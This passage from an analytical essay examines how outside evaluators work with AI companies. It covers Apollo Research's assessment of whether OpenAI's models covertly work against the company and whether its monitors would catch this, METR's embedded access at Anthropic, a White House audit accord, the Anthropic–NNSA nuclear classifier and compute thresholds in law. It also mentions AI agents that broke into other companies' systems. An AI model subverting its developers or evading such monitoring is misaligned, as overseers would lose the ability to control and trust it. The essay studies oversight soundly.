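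The Cardiff rule has a drawback here. The sociologists mainly had to satisfy themselves that their program worked, but an AI evaluation is usually also meant for customers, governments and the public, who have less reason to believe an evaluator that has joined the company. Acquisition is the extreme form of absorption. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good by not selling. As a subsidiary, it could have told OpenAI just as much, and probably more, but others would have had little reason to trust its reassurances.

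### Apollo Research inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Goodfire, METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

The team will assess the claims that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that strong tests do not provoke them to try. It will also assess whether models already in use inside the company have not attempted subversion there, as claimed, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

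For the first of two stages, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to public and unreleased models, snapshots saved during training, training data, evaluation results, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo can also see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, question researchers, and run its own tests with OpenAI's tools and computing power. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes name no model version and refer only to "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which OpenAI presumably selects.

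Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can tell readers what is missing and how the gap affects its conclusions. The fishers on the trawl panel had less recourse, since they could do little but resign when they did not get the data.

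A stricter rule covers conversation. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. Outsiders learn how people in a field think largely by talking to them, so Apollo's staff can learn a good deal that they can't report. There is a case for the rule, since employees speculate and misremember, and they may speak more freely if they know their remarks won't be published. Apollo can also use what it hears to look for records that it can publish. But unwritten habits, such as how seriously engineers take a particular alarm, rarely leave a record.

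Apollo seems to be partly delivering a specified test and partly helping to decide what to test. The four claims specify what Apollo must reach a conclusion about, but Apollo has to understand their purpose to test them, which already takes the work outside the deliverables model. Apollo's role also depends on who drafted the claims. If OpenAI did, Apollo is free to answer the company's questions in its own way but may have had little chance to ask better ones.

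METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has more say over the questions it asks at OpenAI than over what it studies. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). METR sets its own priorities within that run and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns, which is what the Cardiff group wanted from its software firm. The agreement would not cover a failure in a different training run.

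OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. Apollo's four claims could therefore become the kind of boundary object that safety researchers had proposed but did not yet have. OpenAI would use the claims to justify training and using a model, and Apollo would treat them as hypotheses to try to disprove. So far, this is only a plan. OpenAI describes the work as a first phase, and if Apollo's four months began on the day of signing, they will end in mid-March 2027.

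### METR's desks at Anthropic

Anthropic had already promised closer access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that every frontier company should give a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

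Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. According to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

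METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. These terms seem more generous than Apollo's, mainly because Сизов reports no special rule about what employees say.

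This arrangement is close to the ambassadorial model. METR's researchers spend time among Anthropic's, learn how the company thinks about its risks, and explain that thinking to people outside. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. METR's task is harder than that of the gravitational-wave physicists who visited astronomers. The physicists only had to predict what astronomers would prefer, while METR has to judge its hosts, who can end the arrangement.

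METR's researchers do some of the same work as Anthropic's own risk assessors, so they bring contributory expertise as well as fluency. The two groups still seem distinct, since METR publishes under its own name. From October 2026, the collaboration is best classified as a fractionated trading zone, mainly ambassadorial.

### Understanding against independence

An evaluator may come to depend more on a company as it learns more from it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the people it would assess, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the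 people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

Other critics object to the evaluators' politics or philosophy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. These ties need not bias an evaluator in a company's favour and could easily bias it against the company, but they make it easier for people who distrust the movement to dismiss the findings.

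Amodei defends the arrangement by comparing it to banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison supports the claim that an evaluator can learn from daily contact and still be a check. It gives less support on the evaluator's authority, because a bank doesn't choose its supervisor and can't end the supervision, whereas Anthropic invited METR. If METR published something damaging and then lost its laptops, the public would notice, which gives METR some protection. But a gradual loss of access, in which people stop mentioning things over lunch, would be much harder to see.

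Anthropic also wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it for money or operations. Such rules address financial ties but not friendships. But METR's social ties existed before it had desks at Anthropic, so keeping METR out of the building would not have removed them and would only have given it less information.

Some people argue, with good reason, that auditors should keep their distance from the companies they audit. If an auditor applies the same published checks to every company, people can compare the results, and it matters little whether the auditor likes the staff. Financial auditing works partly like this because accountants share long-established rules about what counts as revenue or debt. Frontier AI has no equivalent rules yet. If each company writes the specification for its own audit, even an honest and distant auditor inherits the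 company's blind spots.

When nobody can fully specify the dangers, it seems better for evaluators to work closely with the company and keep a firm right to publish, because readers can allow for a bias that METR has disclosed but not for a test that nobody thought to run. This argument is weaker if only one evaluator works that closely. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. A consulting firm may want to please a client for commercial reasons, but it probably has different friends from METR's, so each could notice something the other would let pass. Replacing the embedded researchers every year or so would also limit friendships, though newcomers would have to learn how the company works.

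### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, between Amodei's promise and the announcement about METR, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

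- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The first two layers keep expertise inside the company, while the third brings in an outside auditor. This could be a sensible answer to the trade-off, because the internal team can explain the company to an auditor who would otherwise need months to learn it. But an auditor who relies on that team may check its account of the controls instead of the controls themselves.

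The accord is voluntary by the procedure used for the other cases. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The prospect of codification is therefore not the credible threat it would be from a president who wanted regulation. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

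Trump defended self-policing by telling reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to examine AI models because they are so complex. That complexity is also why an outside auditor might need more than a checklist.

### Hire by December, set standards by January

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

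Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any minimum standards to audit. If the auditor spends January helping to write the standards, the two sides will have to learn from each other, and the standards may cover dangers the company had overlooked. But the auditor would then be partly assessing its own work, which would make it less independent. If the company writes the standards alone, the auditor stays independent of them but only receives a specification.

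The auditor's purpose is also unsettled. In September Mascellino described the task as assessing whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described it as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In December the White House said the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These are different jobs. To assess controls, an auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that an alarm exists and that someone answers it. To judge whether a model behaves as intended, the auditor has to understand what its designers intended and look for surprises. Monitoring has no natural end, which might explain why no one set a finishing date, though the companies may also have preferred not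 to have one.

Another gap is the quality of the auditors themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Accreditation would help with routine checks, because an outside body can compare an auditor's procedure with a standard. It would help less with the judgement needed to look for a kind of failure that nobody has named yet.

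### What to expect from the new audits

OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, so both companies have outside evaluators who can do more than follow a list. For the other four companies, the easiest option is to hire an auditor to check the company's own minimum standards. There is perhaps a 60% chance that at least three of them will start this way. This estimate is based mostly on the deadlines, which a company could meet by signing a contract before the auditor had examined anything.

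If so, the typology suggests that the contracts will last longer than any exchange of ideas. A company can renew a checklist audit every year because it costs little and rarely forces a change. The first disputes will probably be about scope. For example, an auditor might notice strange model behavior that the standards don't cover and be told that investigating it would be a separate job. The Cardiff group's software firm responded to new needs in much the same way. An auditor who understood the purpose of the audit would be more likely to press the point, but a contract written for deliverables gives the auditor no right to do so.

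The embedded evaluators will probably learn more, but their access is easier to lose. It depends on a company's willingness to keep admitting people who may embarrass it, and that willingness was probably highest in the autumn of 2026, when the public was reading about AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. A few months without such news could weaken it. Early signs of trouble would be evaluators hearing about decisions only afterwards, redactions spreading beyond the agreed categories, or OpenAI often declining to attest to what its employees have told Apollo. Frequent published complaints from the evaluators would not necessarily be a bad sign, since they would show that the evaluators were still free to complain.

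If an outside evaluator got a company to change its plans, that would be stronger evidence of exchange than more published reports. METR might persuade OpenAI to give it access to a second training run, or an auditor might get a company to add a control that was missing from the January standards. Either would mean that the outsider had helped decide what to test. Apollo's agreement will probably provide the earliest evidence of whether these collaborations last, because it expires first among those with known end dates. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to invite the team back after reading what it wrote.

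## Anthropic and the US nuclear agency's joint classifier

METR's researchers learn about Anthropic by using its internal tools and talking to its staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from acquiring them. It could not work with Anthropic as openly as METR does, because it had to keep its weapons knowledge classified and Anthropic had to keep its users' conversations private. In 2025 they still built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Six months after they announced it, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

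Most of the public detail about the work comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it as a success.

### Secrets on both sides

Nuclear weapons and reactors share much of their physics, so an AI company can't simply block the subject. Its model has to refuse requests that could help someone build a weapon while remaining useful to nuclear engineering students. The people who know best where to draw that line are not allowed to explain it to a private company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 states that the company runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. Anthropic relies instead on a formal partnership with the NNSA that dates from February 2024.

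At first, NNSA staff tested the model in a top secret environment. They began in April 2024 by checking Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. The testers could use classified knowledge to question the model and judge its answers without sharing that knowledge with Anthropic. The company received only high-level metrics and guidance, and it does not publish the results.

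A classifier posed the reverse problem: it has to run on conversations at Anthropic, so some of the agency's knowledge had to leave the secure environment. Showing nuclear experts the real conversations it flagged or missed, the obvious way to check it, would have exposed Anthropic's users. Anthropic says this gap between a security agency and a private company was harder to deal with than the technical work.

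### What crossed the boundary

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

The agency also supplied some example prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 artificial ones. Some were concerning and some were benign. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

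| What crossed | What the NNSA could do with it | What Anthropic could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators | Choose how much of its knowledge to release | Build the classifier |
| Artificial prompts | Judge them by classified standards without explaining the judgement | Test the classifier without using anybody's conversation |
| Scores and corrections | See whether the company had understood the indicators | Find errors and fix them |
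| The finished classifier | Nothing directly, as far as the public record shows | Monitor conversations, and offer the method to other companies |

Anthropic might never learn why the NNSA had called a label wrong, whereas the geometers could find the mistake behind their disputed number themselves. Anthropic had to trust the agency and guess at the rule behind the correction. The agency presumably would not want Anthropic to guess too well, because a long series of corrections would reveal roughly what rule its experts use, and part of that rule may be secret.

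### What the test measured

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which headlines reported as "96% accuracy".

Anthropic published percentages rather than counts, but the percentages are enough to work out the mix of prompts. Every error was a missed concerning prompt. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 5.2% of *p* must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%, which makes *p* about 73%. A test of 316 prompts, for example, would match all the published figures:

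| | Concerning | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 0 | 219 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 231 | 85 | 316 |

The detection rate is 219 out of 231, or 94.8%. The accuracy is 219 plus 85 out of 316, or 96.2%.

On this reconstruction, the perfect record on false alarms rests on only about 85 prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 85 of them about 18% of the time. In its account, Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. If it reused them, the figures probably slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy.

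The mix of test prompts matters even more, because nearly three-quarters of them were concerning, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear topics must be harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100,000 such conversations are concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the concerning ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of its flags would be wrong, even though it would classify 99% of the conversations correctly. A company that uses such a classifier therefore needs some way to check the flags.

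### Real conversations

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the announcement on 21 August 2025. By then, Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experiment. Real conversations were less clear-cut than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news.

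Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarises many flagged conversations together, which made it clear that the conversations were about current events. The company says the classifier still performed well, but it has not published a detection rate or a false alarm rate for real use.

In Anthropic's main example of success, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that the company's own testers had entered as part of routine work, without knowing it was running. This was a fair blind check, though prompts written to look dangerous may be more like the artificial test set than like questions from someone hiding their purpose.

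Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the effort "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She has a point, since no public evidence shows that the classifier has prevented any harm. But a classifier can reveal that a user is looking for a weapon even if the model's answers would have been useless. Her argument also weakens as models get better at working out things that were not in their training data.

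### Boundary object or deliverable?

The classifier is the obvious candidate for a boundary object because both sides put their names to it. It qualifies only if each side used it for its own purpose. For the arrangement to last, each side should also have been able to revise it.

The artificial prompts pass this test more easily than the classifier. Anthropic used them to find faults in its software, while the NNSA used them to check whether the company had understood the agency's warning signs without access to its secrets. Both could change the prompts, since the agency supplied examples and checked labels while Anthropic wrote the rest. The prompts also worked much like the Berkeley museum's standardised forms, because a nuclear expert could confirm that a prompt was concerning without giving a reason.

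The classifier could arguably be called a deliverable from the start, because the list of indicators served as a specification that Anthropic could build to without knowing why any given item was there. But Anthropic knew what the classifier was for, and the agency kept correcting it after the first version. Anthropic also planned to use the classifier itself, which is unusual for a supplier.

Since the classifier began running on real traffic, Anthropic has operated it, seen its mistakes and decided what to change. The NNSA benefits if fewer people get help with weapons, as everyone does, but that doesn't make it a user of the classifier. The agency can no longer revise the classifier in the same way, because the most informative mistakes now occur in conversations the agency isn't allowed to see.

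The partners could get around this with the method they used before. Anthropic could write artificial versions of the conversations that caused false alarms, such as people arguing about a news story, and send them to the NNSA for labelling. Its public account doesn't mention this, but describes a repair the company made with its own summarising tool. In a boundary-object zone, it can be an early sign of trouble when one side produces a new version of the object alone, but here privacy explains it.

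The classifier project is best described as a boundary-object zone from about the spring of 2025, when joint development began, until that August. After that, the classifier was closer to a finished deliverable held by one party. This label has perhaps a 70% chance of being right. It fits Anthropic's post about its work with the Energy Department, which lists the classifier's development among past projects. The label would be wrong if Anthropic regularly sends the NNSA statistics from the classifier, such as how often people seem to be seeking weapons, because the NNSA would then have its own use for the tool.

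Testing new models is a separate relation within the same partnership, and Anthropic still described it in the present tense in February 2026. Claude is the boundary object in this testing, as in CAISI's tests. The steady supply of new models should help this exchange outlast the classifier project, which ended with one product.

### The order of February 2026

A dispute between Anthropic and another department, the Pentagon, put the partnership at risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its rules against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth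 then announced that he was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the formal designation came on 4 March and prevents the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in their operations.

The NNSA answers to the Energy Department, so the president's order affected it more directly than the Pentagon's designation did. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement did not mention the classifier or the testing. The outcome of the review does not seem to be public.

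The order threatened the working relationship much more than it threatened the classifier. It told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and NNSA staff use that technology when they question Claude in a secure facility. The classifier runs at Anthropic, on Anthropic's own traffic, and the order did not require the company to switch it off or return the list of indicators.

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In June an official confirmed that one of its Mythos models had found weaknesses in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The phase-out still had two months to run, so the testing did not necessarily break the order. But it suggests officials allowed testing they considered important, and they may have done the same for nuclear-related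 testing.

Anthropic's later documents don't settle whether the partnership ended. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has no section on nuclear risk, although the February card for Opus 4.6 had one. The omission could mean that the partnership had ended, but the company may simply have reorganised its reporting. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February before the president's order, had already left nuclear weapons out of its four categories of catastrophic risk.

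Anthropic's relations with the government as a whole were mixed that autumn. On 25 September it lost its court challenge to the Pentagon's designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Two weeks later it committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research, and on 27 October it announced a discount on Claude for government customers. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists both agreements, and neither is about nuclear testing. The discount would make little sense if civilian agencies could not use Claude, so the February order had probably lost most of its force by then.

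There is perhaps an 85% chance that the classifier, or a successor based on the same indicators, is still running. Anthropic controls it and would have trouble explaining why it had turned off a nuclear safeguard. Its continued use would not make the collaboration last, just as the survey net did not make the trawl panel last. A classifier built on a list from 2025 will also go out of date as models learn more and users find new ways to ask.

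It is harder to say whether the NNSA and Anthropic are still exchanging anything. They still need each other, since Anthropic has no nuclear evaluations of its own and the agency can't test unreleased models without the company's help. That need and the thaw in October make it perhaps 60% likely that testing continued or had resumed by December 2026. A revised list of indicators would be good evidence that it did, as would a report of NNSA tests on any model Anthropic released after the February order.

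## Training-compute thresholds shared by engineers and lawmakers

Engineers and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York share a count of the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. This is simpler than the list of warning signs that Anthropic used to build its nuclear classifier without always knowing the reasons behind them. Engineers use the count to describe a training run, and lawyers use it to determine which companies have legal duties. A company whose count exceeds a threshold set in law takes on duties such as assessing the model's risks and reporting accidents.

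Lawmakers have to choose the value of a legal threshold, and they may later need to change it, because there is no correct value to discover. String theorists and geometers, by contrast, disagreed about a number that both could calculate, so one side had to be wrong.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns from text cut into short pieces, called tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. This gives the usual estimate:

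*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 4% below the threshold of 10²⁶ used in California and New York. Training the model on 5% more data, or 42 trillion tokens, would raise the total to 1.008 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds, but would probably make no noticeable difference to what the model could do.

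The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let companies calculate training compute from their hardware. A company multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 25,000 such chips would take about 90 days to train the model on 40 trillion tokens. If they averaged 55% of their top speed instead, they would perform about 1.06 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days.

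Such small differences matter because nobody knows these totals exactly. The Commission accepts an estimate if the company believes it is accurate to within 30%. For the 40-trillion-token model, that allows estimates from about 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. The whole range is above the European threshold, but California's threshold falls inside it, and California's definition includes no margin of error.

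The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters to process each token, but many recent models use only some of them. For those models, *N* should include only the parameters used for each token.

### What the number decides

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

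The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they may have to send the notice before training begins. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

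The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ threshold, which still appears in the text dated 27 July on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any company that trains one, or starts a run intended to reach that total, must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments.

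New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives companies less time to report an incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption that the company can contest | The model counts as a frontier model | The model counts as a frontier model |
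| Can officials add a model below the line? | Yes | No | No |
| Extra test for the fuller duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Signed September 2025 | 1 January 2027 |

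The main penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers, so in practice revenue matters at least as much as compute. A small company that crossed 10²⁶ would have to publish its short report, but those clauses set no fine if it didn't.

New York originally relied more heavily on compute. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of companies with the fuller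 duties. A well-funded start-up that spends heavily on training but has little revenue would now fall outside that group.

The three laws also differ slightly in which computation counts. California and New York include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Commission wants companies to include all computation that contributed to the model's abilities, even what another model used to generate text for its training. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the text is publicly available. The same model could therefore have different totals under EU and California rules.

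### How the number loses its link to danger

The strongest criticism of training-compute thresholds is that lawmakers fix an amount of compute, while engineers keep changing what a model trained with that amount can do. The danger comes from the model's capabilities, which compute doesn't directly measure.

Better training methods let companies reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the number needed halved every year (a hypothetical rate), an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A company could then build a model with that ability without crossing any of the three thresholds.

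A case from 2025 suggests that this is a practical problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3, and reported that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The additional training for R1 would have raised the total somewhat. R1 was close to the frontier in the abilities these tests measured, though good results on them don't make a model dangerous.

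Distillation, in which engineers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a larger gap. The smaller model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities with relatively little computation. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10²³ operations in all. If the smaller model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, training it takes another 2.7 × 10²⁴. The total is 3.5 × 10²⁴, well below the European threshold, because the Commission does not require companies to count the 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations that trained the stronger model.

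One reason to leave those operations out is that counting them would put every small model distilled from a large one above the threshold from the start, however limited it was. The Commission also treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model, which may stop a company from escaping its duties by distilling its own system. The gap is clearer when someone else does the distilling. New York's original act covered some distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, a provision that a legal commentary on Mondaq partly describes, but the amended act has no such clause.

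None of the three counts includes the compute used to run a model after training. A model given an hour to reason often solves problems that it can't solve in a minute, and users can run many copies at once. This doesn't change its training total, so a company can make the model more capable after release without bringing it closer to a legal threshold.

The threshold can also cover too many models. The EU's presumption is meant for the most advanced models, a group that keeps changing, but the threshold has stayed the same. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Many of them presumably won't be among the most advanced. If dozens of providers then contest their classification, the Commission's staff will have less time for the models that matter most.

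### The case for a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can treat compute as an easy first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. They don't need to claim that compute measures danger, because crossing the threshold only triggers an examination and doesn't show what it will find.

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable criterion for now because companies can estimate a single number fairly easily. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, but it lists exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess isn't general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ operations.

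The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can calculate a model's total training compute before training begins. The classified hacking test that the US government now uses measures a dangerous ability directly, which compute does not, but it can be run only once there is a model to test. Compute is also harder to fake than a test result, because hiding a large training run means concealing thousands of chips running for months.

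Compute seems worth keeping as a first filter, provided that officials have some way to regulate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate smaller models. California and New York have no equivalent power, so the criticism is considerably stronger against their laws. California's legislators partly conceded this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risks" in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

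Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also burden more companies whose models are harmless. That burden is modest if companies only have to send a notice and a few test results, but much heavier if they have to meet the full set of duties. A low threshold for notices and a separate test of what a model can do for the heavier duties would therefore probably work better than one threshold for both.

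### Boundary object, standard or weapon?

Training compute passes the simple test for a boundary object. Engineers use it to decide how many chips to reserve and to predict how well a model will perform. Lawyers use the same figure to decide whether a company must notify anyone. Both groups can use it without officials knowing how to train a model or engineers having a theory of systemic risk.

Collins and colleagues warn that the label "boundary object" should explain something. Here it explains how people with so little shared knowledge can settle a question quickly. But Susan Leigh Star, who introduced the term with James Griesemer in their study of the Berkeley museum, later argued in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that people had concentrated on how groups can interpret an object differently and had neglected two other parts of the idea. The object must fit the groups'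 information needs and ways of working. The groups must also keep moving between a loose version that they share and more precise versions for their own use. Star added that the concept is not useful at every scale.

The European arrangement meets these stricter conditions fairly well. Companies send estimates to a particular office, which can question them. The AI Act refers only loosely to the total computation used for training, and engineers need to know whether that includes discarded text or failed experiments. After a public consultation and advice from a pool of experts, the Commission published detailed lists of what counts, which it expects to revise as the technology changes. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the consultation draft suggested a lower threshold of 10²² operations. The Commission raised it to 10²³, explaining that its examples below the new figure were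 research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover.

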